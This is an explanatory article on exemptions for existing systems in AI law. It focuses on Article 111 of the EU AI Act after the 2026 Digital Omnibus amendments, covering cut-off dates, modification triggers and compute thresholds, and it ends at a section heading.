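# Exemptions for Existing Systems in AI Regulation

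## What an exemption for existing systems is and why lawmakers write one

An exemption for existing systems keeps a new rule from applying, temporarily or permanently, to things that people were already using when the rule took effect. Clean-air laws, car safety standards and building codes have contained such exemptions for decades, and AI laws now do too. A carve-out is any wording in a law, treaty or directive that exempts a class of systems from a rule that would otherwise cover them. A grandfather clause is a carve-out for whatever existed or was in use before a stated date.

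Suppose two companies, Early and Late, each sell European employers a program that ranks job applicants. The programs work identically and make the same mistakes. Early makes its first sale to a private employer on 1 December 2027, and Late makes its first on 3 December. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, lists hiring as a sensitive field, so both programs are high-risk AI systems. (Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this class also includes AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys.) Late has to manage its program's risks, check the program's data for bias and complete a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Early has to do none of this and may keep selling copies as long as it doesn't change the design, although the Act's bans and the EU's data-protection law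 still apply to it.

A cut-off date separates exempt systems from covered ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date at 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields. For the program to be exempt, the company must have placed it on the market before then. In EU product law, this means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a business.

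### Four forms of exemption

To apply a cut-off date, a regulator needs to know when something happened, and contracts, invoices and release notes will usually show that. It is harder to decide whether a copy that Early sells in 2031 is still the product of 2027. A factory has one opening date, but a company can copy software without limit. Drafters must therefore also choose whether the date applies to each copy or to the product as a whole, and the EU chose the product as a whole.

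A modification trigger ends a system's exemption once someone has changed the system enough. To apply it, the regulator must compare two versions of the system, which requires a reliable record of the older one. An exempt company may never have had a duty to keep that record. The regulator must also judge how much change is enough. The EU's data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2021), complained that the draft AI Act left the threshold for "significant changes" unclear. Five years later, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, was still writing guidelines on the closely related concept of substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

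A numerical threshold can exempt existing systems without mentioning them. AI laws usually base the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most powerful models. Such laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, for presuming that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems) poses systemic risks. If every model in service is below the threshold when the law passes,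 the law exempts them all. The exemption doesn't depend on a model's age, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the state definition whether it came out three years ago or comes out next spring. An inspector can't determine the number of operations from the finished model and has to rely on the developer's records or an outside estimate.

The remaining form of exemption leaves a category of systems out of a definition. Autonomous weapon systems, for example, are commonly described as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have discussed rules for them for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). If states agreed on a narrower definition that excluded, say, guns that only shoot down incoming missiles, the treaty would not cover weapons that navies have operated for decades, or new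 models of the same kind. To apply this form of exemption, a regulator must find out what a system does or what it is for. For weapons, that may require examining software that foreign inspectors cannot access. For civilian AI, the regulator often relies on the maker for this information because, as Skadden notes, classification as high-risk depends on the system's intended use.

Lawmakers combine these forms. Early, for example, is exempt because of a cut-off date, but a modification trigger can end its exemption.

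### How long an exemption lasts, and whether anyone meant it

Early's exemption is permanent in the sense that it has no end date. A transition period is a temporary exemption, after which old systems must comply too. Article 111 of the AI Act contains both kinds, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces its current wording. Providers of general-purpose AI models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Early had designed its program for public authorities, it would have had until 2 August 2030. Readers can't rely on the labels in legal texts to tell the two kinds apart. The preamble of the 2026 regulation, for example, calls Early's exemption a "grace period" even though it has no end date.

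Defending a transition period requires showing that compliance takes time, but a permanent exemption requires the stronger claim that some systems should never have to comply, however much time their owners get to prepare.

Some exemptions are deliberate, and others are side effects of where a rule draws its line. A grandfather clause is always deliberate, and its drafters usually give reasons that critics can test. A compute threshold may exempt models already in use because legislators wanted to spare them, or because legislators picked a round number with future models in mind and nobody checked which existing ones it would cover. Both kinds of exemption have the same effect on the day of enactment, but they are likely to fare differently later, because reviewers have no stated purpose to judge an unintended exemption against. Exemptions created by definitions can be hard to classify as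 deliberate or unintended. A government that proposes a narrow definition of autonomous weapons may sincerely think it the best one and may also own weapons that the definition exempts, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each consideration mattered.

### Why exempt existing systems

The oldest argument is about fairness. People plan around the legal consequences their actions have at the time, and a retroactive law changes those consequences afterward. Frisch (2007) traces the traditional disrepute of retroactive laws to this concern. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court wrote that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted." Early broke no law when it built its program. A duty to comply from 2028 onward would not punish Early for anything it did in 2027, but such a duty can still hurt a company whose investment made sense only under the old rules.

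Economists make a different argument, based on the cost of refitting. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a factory that installed a lawful smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better and cheaper one became available. A new factory should install the better scrubber, but the old factory perhaps should not, because it would pay the full price of the new scrubber while society would gain only the improvement over the old one.

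In a hypothetical example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 10 percent with no safety device, 4 percent with the old device and 2 percent with the new one, so the expected harm is $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 respectively. The new device costs $15,000. At a new plant, it prevents $40,000 of expected harm and is well worth buying. At a plant that already has the old device, it prevents only another $10,000, so forcing the owner to switch would waste $5,000.

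This reasoning may apply less to Early, whose program may have no older safeguard. Compliance would then prevent something closer to the $40,000 in harm. Shavell holds that an exemption can still be right where no earlier rule existed, but the argument then depends on the refit costing much more than building the safeguard in from the start. In the example, the refit would have to cost more than $40,000. Retraining a model because nobody documented its original data might well cost that much.

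Shavell also limits the argument to durable precautions, which keep reducing risk after someone has paid for them. Inspecting a tank for leaks costs the same each week whatever the owner did last year, so the tank's history is no reason to excuse the owner from inspections. By the same reasoning, Early might deserve relief from redesigning its program but not from monitoring it. The boundary is somewhat blurred, since Shavell counts staff training and reporting procedures as partly durable. Still, the refitting argument does not justify an exemption from every high-risk duty.

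Shavell's later article, *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, adds a further consideration, the risk that changes in the law pose to companies. Companies can insure against fire because it strikes a few of them at a time, but they largely cannot insure against a change in the law because it affects all of them together. In Shavell's model, when companies must bear that risk themselves, the best new standard is somewhat milder than the one that would otherwise be efficient.

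The AI Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists continuity of service as a reason for treating existing systems differently, along with legal certainty and time to adapt. A hospital or benefits office that depends on a program cannot always switch it off at once when the paperwork is incomplete, and the people it serves may be worse off without the program. This mostly supports a transition period. It supports a permanent exemption only for systems that nobody can bring into compliance, for instance because the maker has gone out of business.

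Lawmakers also exempt existing systems because supervisors have limited capacity. If every system in use needed an assessment on the same day, the backlog would take years to clear and would delay the assessment of new systems, which supervisors can still influence before release. This is a practical concern in the European Union, which postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 partly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

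Lawmakers also exempt existing systems to win consent, because the realistic alternative may be no rule at all. Owners of existing equipment know who they are and can organise, while future buyers of equipment not yet built cannot. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) cites the California car owners who fought off a requirement to refit their cars in the 1960s. Exempting such owners removes much of the opposition, as the Cato Institute's *Air Pollution Regulation Grandfathering* observes of air-pollution law. Consent matters even more for a treaty, because a state that refuses to join is not bound at all.

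### Why refuse the exemption

The argument against an exemption is that it lets harm continue. An applicant whom Early's program wrongly rejects is no better off than one whom Late's program wrongly rejects, and neither of them relied on the old law or profited from it. The EDPB and EDPS wanted systems already in operation to meet every requirement after an implementation phase. They pointed out that the draft Act would already apply only two years after entering into force, and saw no reason to give existing systems longer. They also objected to letting a system keep its exemption as long as it is unchanged, because the threats to it change. A program that was safe against the attacks of 2027 may be easy to subvert in 2030 even if its design has stayed the same. Both bodies restated their objection to the exemption in January 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion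 on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Exemptions also favour firms already in the market. Late bears costs that Early does not, even though its product is no worse. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells wondered in *The AI Act* whether the Act's original cut-off created an unfair market advantage. Stavins argues that established firms gain from anything that makes entry expensive, so they have reason to support strict standards as long as the standards fall on newcomers. On this view, established firms consent to a law that exempts their systems partly because it makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.

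The most developed objection is that exemptions give firms an incentive to keep old systems. Setting stricter standards for new units than for old ones is called vintage-differentiated regulation, and Stavins derives its effect from a simple model of when a firm replaces a machine. Upkeep costs rise as the machine ages. Under competition, the firm runs it until upkeep costs equal the net revenue it brings in, then scraps it. A firm buys a new machine only if the machine's discounted lifetime earnings cover its purchase price. If a rule makes new machines more expensive but leaves old ones alone, firms buy new machines only once net revenue per machine has risen enough to cover the higher price. At that higher revenue, an old machine is worth running for longer, so firms retire old equipment later. This happened with the American coal plants that, according to Power Magazine, ran decades longer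 than they otherwise would have.

Tightening the standard for new machines can even increase total pollution for a while. This can happen when newer machines would have been cleaner even without the rule, because each delayed replacement keeps a dirtier machine running. Whether AI meets that condition probably depends on the system. A hiring program from 2027 may well be less accurate than its successors, whereas the newest general-purpose models can do more than older ones, including more harmful things. Software also does not wear out as a boiler does, and the EU's rule lets Early add new copies to the exempt stock, which no power company could do with its old plants.

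Firms can also respond before the date arrives. If Early had planned to launch its program in the spring of 2028 but moved the launch up to 1 December 2027, it would have escaped the rule without making the program any safer. This is called gaming, which means changing a system, its label or its timing to escape a rule without reducing the risk the rule addresses. Companies that expect an exemption also have little reason to prepare for a law they can see coming. Michael Graetz, Louis Kaplow, Daniel Shaviro and others have concluded, in economic and legal writing on transitions, that exempting existing parties is often bad for society. Shavell answers that this conclusion holds only where liability is strict, meaning that a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. Under strict liability, a company already weighs the cost of a refit against the harm it would prevent,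 so it needs no exemption to make the right choice. Under a regulatory standard, however, it must refit even when that is wasteful, unless it is exempted. Shavell still criticises the exemption for old American power plants, because it lasted so long and let owners modify the plants significantly without losing it.

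## Cut-off dates in the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the AI Act contains its exemptions for existing systems. Most of them are transition periods. The permanent one is Early's, which covers most high-risk systems. The European Union enlarged it in July 2026 through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the article as amended.

| Existing system | Cut-off date | What operators must do |
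|---|---|---|
| AI components of the EU's large databases for borders and policing | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems in the listed fields, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| Other high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as above | Comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
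| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

### Systems with a deadline

The databases include the Visa Information System, in which EU states keep and check visa applications. An AI component added to one of these databases before 2 August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030. The EU must consider the Act's requirements whenever it evaluates one of the databases, so some pressure to comply should come before that deadline.

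The 2026 amendment did not change the database cut-off, which looks like a minor oversight. That cut-off used to fall a year after the one for other high-risk systems, and it now falls four months before the one for the listed fields. A component added to the Visa Information System in October 2027 would miss the database cut-off but would apparently still qualify under the rule for public authorities. It would then have to comply by 2 August 2030, five months sooner than a component added in spring 2027.

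For public authorities, the exemption works as a transition period. A benefits office that starts using a claims-assessment program in November 2027 has until August 2030 to make it comply, while a bank that starts using a credit-scoring program the same month may keep it unchanged indefinitely. The deadline applies to systems "intended to be used by public authorities". Article 111 does not address a program designed for private firms that a ministry later buys.

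Lawyers at Hogan Lovells point out that a general-purpose model's release date determines only the year the duties begin. Even the oldest models must comply by August 2027, so the law doesn't rely on a modification to trigger their duties. Early's hiring program could therefore be permanently exempt while running on another company's model that must comply.

The shortest transition period, for synthetic content, ended on 2 December 2026. It applied to Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the amendment, would have given existing generators six months. Parliament and the Council cut this to four, and the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the change in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*. According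 to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extra time covered only marking, not the duties of companies that offer chatbots or of people who use AI to make deepfakes.

Hogan Lovells had noticed that the original Article 111 did not mention chatbots and content generators. Readers could conclude either that all existing ones had to comply from 2 August 2026 or that they never had to. The new paragraph favours the stricter reading, because giving existing generators four more months to comply would make little sense if the duty didn't apply to them. The same reasoning probably applies to existing chatbots, which got no extra time.

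### No exemption from the bans

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices, including general social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, the use of AI to read employees' emotions at work. Most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The exemptions for databases and for high-risk systems both begin with the words "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5", so neither protects a banned practice. An employer that had monitored its workers' moods by video since 2019 had to stop, because Article 5 bans using such a system as well as selling it.

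The 2026 amendment added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the bans by supplying a system intended for either purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse the request. The bans do not exempt older image generators, whose makers had about four months after the law's publication to comply.

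The EU imposes changes on existing systems at short notice when it considers the harm grave enough, but it evidently did not consider the harm from a biased hiring program that grave.

### How far the permanent exemption reaches

Under Article 111, "this Regulation" applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly from the cut-off date onward. Operators include the organisations that use a system as well as the company that sells it, and "this Regulation" covers the duties of both. An employer that uses Early's program is therefore exempt from the Act's duties on users, such as assigning competent people to oversee the program and telling applicants that it plays a part in the decision. These duties cost an employer about the same whether the program dates from 2027 or 2028, so Shavell's refitting argument gives little reason to waive them.

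"This Regulation" means the whole Act, not only its chapter on high-risk systems. Suppose a company launched a chatbot in 2025 that interviews job applicants and scores their answers. Read literally, Article 111 exempts the company even from the duty to tell applicants they are talking to a machine. A shop's chatbot that recommends shoes has no such exemption, because it is not high-risk. A court might well refuse to read the article so broadly, because that would treat the riskier system more lightly. But recital 39, one of the numbered explanations in the amending law's preamble, also describes exempt systems as free of "any additional obligations".

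### How postponing the rules moved the cut-off

The original Article 111 set the cut-off for high-risk systems at 2 August 2026. The amended version replaces that date with "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter on high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). The EU therefore also postponed the cut-off when it postponed the rules.

In the listed fields, the rules and the cut-off originally had the same date, and the amendment delayed both by 16 months. For AI in regulated products, it delayed the cut-off by more than the rules. Originally, the rules for these products were to start on 2 August 2027, but the cut-off was 2 August 2026. A manufacturer that first sold an AI safety component for lifts in January 2027 would have had no high-risk duties for seven months and would then have had to comply. The amendment delayed the rules by one year and the cut-off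 by two, so both now fall on 2 August 2028 and the lift component is permanently exempt.

The table uses three different launch dates to show how the Act applies to a hiring program that a company sells only to private employers and never redesigns.

| First sale | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| November 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt |
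| January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

The later cut-off most obviously benefits the company that launches in November, but it also helps one that launched in July 2026. Only design changes made from the cut-off onward can end the exemption. Under the original text, the company that launched in July would have had to avoid significant changes from August 2026 to stay exempt. Now it can rebuild the program freely until 2 December 2027 and keep the exemption for the last version. If the company had designed the program for public authorities, each "exempt" in the table would become "must comply by 2 August 2030".

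The Commission described its proposed amendments as "technical in nature" and prepared no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments "do not affect the scope of the regulated AI systems". This is true of the list of high-risk uses, which still includes hiring, but it is hard to reconcile with the November launch. The original law would have regulated the program launched then, while the amended law does not unless the company redesigns it.

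The EU could also have postponed the rules but left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. Programs launched in the meantime would have had no high-risk duties until December 2027 but would have had to comply after that, which is how the original text treated the lift component.

Any further postponement will now enlarge the exempt class unless legislators also rewrite Article 111. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the way the EU reopened the law, arguing that if legislators can reopen a digital-rights law before it applies, powerful companies will treat the period before application as a second chance to weaken it. A company with a product almost ready for sale now also has a reason to ask for delay, because a delay could permanently exempt that product from the rules.

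### Which date is "the date of application of Chapter III"?

The amended wording treats Chapter III as having a single date of application, but Article 113, which Eduverse reproduces, gives parts of the chapter different dates. Section 4, on the authorities and bodies that oversee conformity assessments, has applied since 2 August 2025. Sections 1 to 3, which define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties, apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rest of the chapter, including Section 5 on standards, certificates and registration, applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still calls that day an important milestone, though the full high-risk regime no longer starts then.

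Nobody is likely to argue that the cut-off date falls in 2025. That reading would exempt fewer systems than the original law did, although the stated aim was to give providers more time. Section 4 is also mostly about public authorities and testing bodies.

The case for 2 August 2026 is more serious. An applicant whom Early's program rejected could argue that Chapter III began to apply on that date with most of the Act, and that the later dates are exceptions for three of its sections. Early's program, first sold in December 2027, would then have no exemption. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a May 2026 legal analysis also found that the cut-off had stayed in August 2026, on the ground that the Omnibus had postponed the duties without explicitly moving the cut-off. But this report is second-hand, and the analysis was published two months before the official text, which did replace the fixed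 date.

The better reading is that there are two cut-offs, one for each kind of high-risk system. Legislators would have had no reason to delete "2 August 2026" if they had wanted to keep that date. Recital 39 describes the exemption as covering systems on the market before the "relevant provisions" apply, and the provisions that matter to a provider are mainly those in Sections 1 to 3. The Commission's explanatory memorandum also presents the change to Article 111 as a consequence of other amendments in the package, apparently the new start dates.

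The recital has its own drafting flaw. It refers twice to "the date specified in Article 111(2)", but the only date left in that paragraph is 2 August 2030, the deadline for public authorities.

The awkward phrase probably goes back to the Commission's proposal, which did not fix a start date. The rules for the listed fields would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available, and the rules for regulated products twelve months after. The dates now in the law were only the latest possible start dates. Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) warned that there was no clear test of whether those aids were adequate, which left the timing uncertain. Parliament and the Council then fixed the dates. This gave companies certainty, but it also let them know well in advance when they would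 have to release a system for it to be exempt.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning for good. Until it does, companies that launch systems between August 2026 and the new cut-offs face a small risk that they are not exempt.

### One unit shelters the rest

Recital 39 also states that the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system. If a company has "lawfully placed on the market or put into service" at least "one individual unit" before the cut-off, then "other individual units of the same type and model" are exempt too. The recital calls the date of the first unit "the decisive factor". The company may continue to supply further units "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

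The wording comes almost unchanged from the Commission's proposal, and both texts describe it as a clarification. It is more generous than the usual approach in EU product law, which applies the concept of placing on the market to each individual item. A toy that leaves the factory after a new rule takes effect must normally meet that rule, even if the company has sold identical toys for years. Under that approach, each copy of Early's program supplied after the cut-off would have to comply.

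The rule can be defended on practical grounds. Without the rule, a hospital that runs forty copies of a program and adds one more would have identical copies with different legal duties, and its staff could not tell them apart. When many customers use the same software over the internet, it may not even be clear what counts as a separate unit.

Still, the rule makes an exemption easy to obtain. The recital sets no minimum number of sales and does not require the first customer to be independent of the seller. Supplying one copy to a friendly employer would apparently be enough. A company might not even need a customer, because the Act also treats a system as put into service when its maker starts using it for its intended purpose. A recruitment firm could run a new program on its own applicants in November 2027 and start selling it the following year.

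A regulator could use several weak points in the rule. It protects later units only if the first was "lawfully" supplied, but the recital does not specify which laws count. If data-protection or equality law counts, an authority could challenge the exemption by showing that the first unit was supplied unlawfully. The recital also does not define "type and model", which is easier to apply to a lift than to a program that its maker updates every week. Finally, the rule appears only in a recital. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the law's articles, and Article 111 mentions neither types nor first units.

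### The dispute over the loophole

Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, writing when the cut-off was still August 2026, called the permanent exemption a "temporal loophole". They compared it with ordinary product-safety law, which usually sets a final date after which non-compliant products must leave the market. The AI Act sets such a date for general-purpose models but not for private high-risk systems, and the lawyers could not see why. The Act's original preamble mentions continuity, and some commentators had suggested that the exemption would prevent a flood of court cases. The lawyers found neither reason convincing, given the Act's aim of protecting people from harmful AI.

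The lawyers argued that most high-risk systems serve one specific purpose and may never need a significant redesign, so the problem may persist. This could happen even though AI develops quickly and companies may soon scrap some old systems or change them enough to lose the exemption.

The postponement turned this into a political dispute. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview with Soares (2026) for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. His main concern was that companies could launch systems early to avoid the rules. The incentive is strongest for riskier systems, because they would otherwise carry the heaviest duties. On this argument, the exemption disproportionately draws the more dangerous systems onto the market before the rules start.

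Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027, for example, might stay outside the law indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, expected that "a large part" of the high-risk systems launched before then would never have to comply.

The Commission argued that if the high-risk rules started before the technical standards and national authorities were ready, costs would rise sharply and the rules might not be applied effectively. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* supports part of this argument, reporting that the original date was widely considered unworkable for industry because the standards were unfinished. On Article 111, the Commission wanted to give providers enough time and clarify which rules applied to systems already in use.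 For synthetic content, it argued that a transition period would let companies adapt "without disrupting the market".

These reasons support a delay better than a permanent exemption, because a company that launches a system before the standards are finished could still comply a year or two after they appear. The Act already requires this of public authorities, even though a benefits office may find it harder than a private employer to stop using its software.

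Legal certainty does not require a permanent exemption either. "Comply by 2 August 2030" is at least as clear as "comply if the design changes significantly", which companies and regulators still have to interpret. The best remaining argument is probably Shavell's, about the cost of refitting, but that cost varies from system to system and the exemption applies regardless of it.

### Are companies hurrying their launches?

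Vranken told Soares that some companies "might abuse this timeline" and race to launch risky systems before the end of 2027. Neither he nor Lagodinsky named a company that had done so, and Soares's article gives no example, so for now the prediction is based only on companies' incentive to launch early.

Companies seem to have noticed the benefit. Cooley's guide listed "extended grace periods" among the changes businesses should know about. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that EU banks were pleased with the postponement. Neither source shows that any company changed a launch date, and banks may welcome more time simply because they intend to use it to comply.

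Evidence that companies bring launches forward to beat a cut-off would be hard to find, because they have no reason to say so and can usually give an ordinary commercial explanation. A clearer sign would be an unusual number of first sales just before a cut-off, followed by a lull. Researchers could look for this in July 2026. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the original cut-off, so a cautious company with a finished product had reason to sell at least one copy that month in case the postponement failed. November 2027 will be a larger test. Researchers would need a list of high-risk systems with their launch dates, and the Act's public register may not provide one, since exempt providers appear to have no duty to register.

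The incentive to launch early also has a limit. A company that rushes out an unfinished hiring program in November 2027 gets an exemption for that version. If it then replaces the scoring method because customers complain about poor matches, it may have to meet all the high-risk requirements. Launching early helps most if a company's product is already good enough to sell unchanged for years, or if the company expects regulators to overlook later changes.

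## When a changed system loses its exemption

Early keeps its exemption only while it leaves the design of its hiring program largely unchanged. A lift can run for years without a redesign, but a deployed AI program rarely goes a month without some change. Most of these changes are too small for anyone to consider the result a new product.

CERRE sorts the changes by where they happen. A company can alter the model at the core of a system, for instance by retraining it on newer data. It can leave the model alone and rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. It can also loosen the filters on the model's output or change who checks the results. Some changes don't alter the code. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings screen to lower the score that applicants need for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews.

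Even people who know a system well can disagree about whether it is still the same one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a program that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider points to the program's stable accuracy and insists that nothing essential has changed. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations no longer help them talk to families. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only while it keeps its function and its commitments on matters such as fairness and explanation, and meets those commitments to the same degree. By that standard, the hospital has a new system unless the provider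 had planned the changes from the start.

### The EU test

Article 111 does not define the "significant changes" in design that end an exemption. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells point out that recital 177 links the phrase to "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) does define. A change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
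- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose covered by that assessment.

The idea comes from EU product law. CERRE explains that the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in an unforeseen way and the change has created a different hazard or a higher risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The Blue Guide's test is therefore whether risk has increased, while the Act's is whether compliance is "affected". Read literally, the Act's test also covers a repair that makes a program fairer.

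Changing the system has much heavier consequences for Early than for Late. If Late substantially modifies its program, it needs a new conformity assessment, but under the Blue Guide's approach it does not have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. Early has no previous tests to reuse. Recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 regulation makes clear that a significant design change would require Early to comply fully, including by undergoing a conformity assessment.

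The definition is also hard to apply to exempt systems, because it assumes an initial conformity assessment and Early never carried one out. On a strict reading, every change to Early's program is therefore unforeseen, so the first condition excludes nothing. The second condition depends on how a change affects compliance with requirements that the program never had to meet. An authority could sensibly compare how well the old and new versions would have met them, but it would need to know how accurate and how biased the program was on the cut-off date.

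A company covered by the Act has to document changes to its system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the documentation requirements into questions for providers, including how they tell relevant changes from minor ones, and when and why they made each change. Early would be prudent to keep these records too, because they may be its best evidence that it is still exempt.

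Official guidance has been slow to arrive. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, but they cover only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). CERRE recommends that the AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification include lists of changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, and points to EU guidance on medical-device software that already combines such examples with a flowchart. That guidance is an unusually close precedent because it concerns older devices that manufacturers may keep selling under certificates issued before the current law.

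### Changes planned in advance

The Act has a rule for systems that keep learning after their release. Under Article 43(4), a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Late could declare in 2028 that it will retrain its program every month on the previous year's applications, and that selection rates for men and women will stay within a stated range. As long as those rates stay within the range, Late can retrain without a new assessment.

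The meaning of "foreseen" is less clear when a provider knows that a program's behaviour will change but can't predict how. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the Commission has not yet addressed this question. It matters most for programs that learn continuously from their users, because their makers can limit how far the behaviour changes but can't describe the changes in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar system, which Congress explicitly authorized in 2022. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The ordinary rules still apply to changes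 outside the plan.

FDA reviewers can reject a plan that is too vague, but in the EU the maker of a hiring program normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to approve its plan beforehand. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that writes "periodic retraining and model upgrades" into its documents may hope that almost no later change will count as substantial. An authority could respond that such a loose phrase does not determine any change in advance, but it would first have to open a case.

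Advance plans have a further weakness when one program uses another's output. CERRE imagines a hospital whose risk-scoring program receives an update, covered by a plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. A second vendor's program uses the scores to trigger alarms on the ward, and it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

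Early apparently cannot use Article 43(4), because it has no initial conformity assessment in which to plan changes. Monthly retraining, which is routine for Late, therefore puts Early's exemption in some doubt. The EU could have let companies like Early file a change plan before the cut-off date, which would have created the missing baseline with little effort.

### Modifying a general-purpose model

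A separate test determines when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself, with a provider's duties. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

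Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which puts the guide figure of one third at 10^26. A software company that fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) with 4 × 10^25 operations uses about 13 percent as much compute as the original training, which is below the guide figure. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations uses 40 percent as much, which is above it.

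Now suppose the software company fine-tunes the model three times, with 4 × 10^25 operations each time. The total is again 1.2 × 10^26, but no single modification reaches one third. If the company may compare each modification with the version just before it, the permitted amount grows with each one. A modification just under one third multiplies the model's total compute by almost 4/3, so three of them multiply it by almost (4/3)^3, or about 2.4. The ratio alone does not determine whether earlier modifications count, so a company close to the limit has a reason to split up its work.

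The figure is also so high that few modifiers will come near it. Compute is a poor measure of danger here, because training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. But a company can check before starting work whether it will reach the figure, which is harder to do with a phrase like "significant change in capabilities".

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would be stricter for large models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used such a threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The software company's first modification would have passed that threshold, although it used only 13 percent of the original compute.

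Before the Commission published its guidelines, lawyers were unsure whether a modified model shared the original's transition period. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every version of a model released before August 2025 should share it. The firm thought it would be "farcical" to regulate a small adjustment while the original model was still exempt. A modifier would also struggle to document changes to an architecture that the original developer had not documented. The one-third figure deals with most of this concern, because someone who makes a small adjustment does not become a provider. The firm's proposal goes too far for large modifications, because it would let a company put more compute into an old model than its developer originally used and still keep the transition period, though only until August 2027.

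### California's "substantially modified" models

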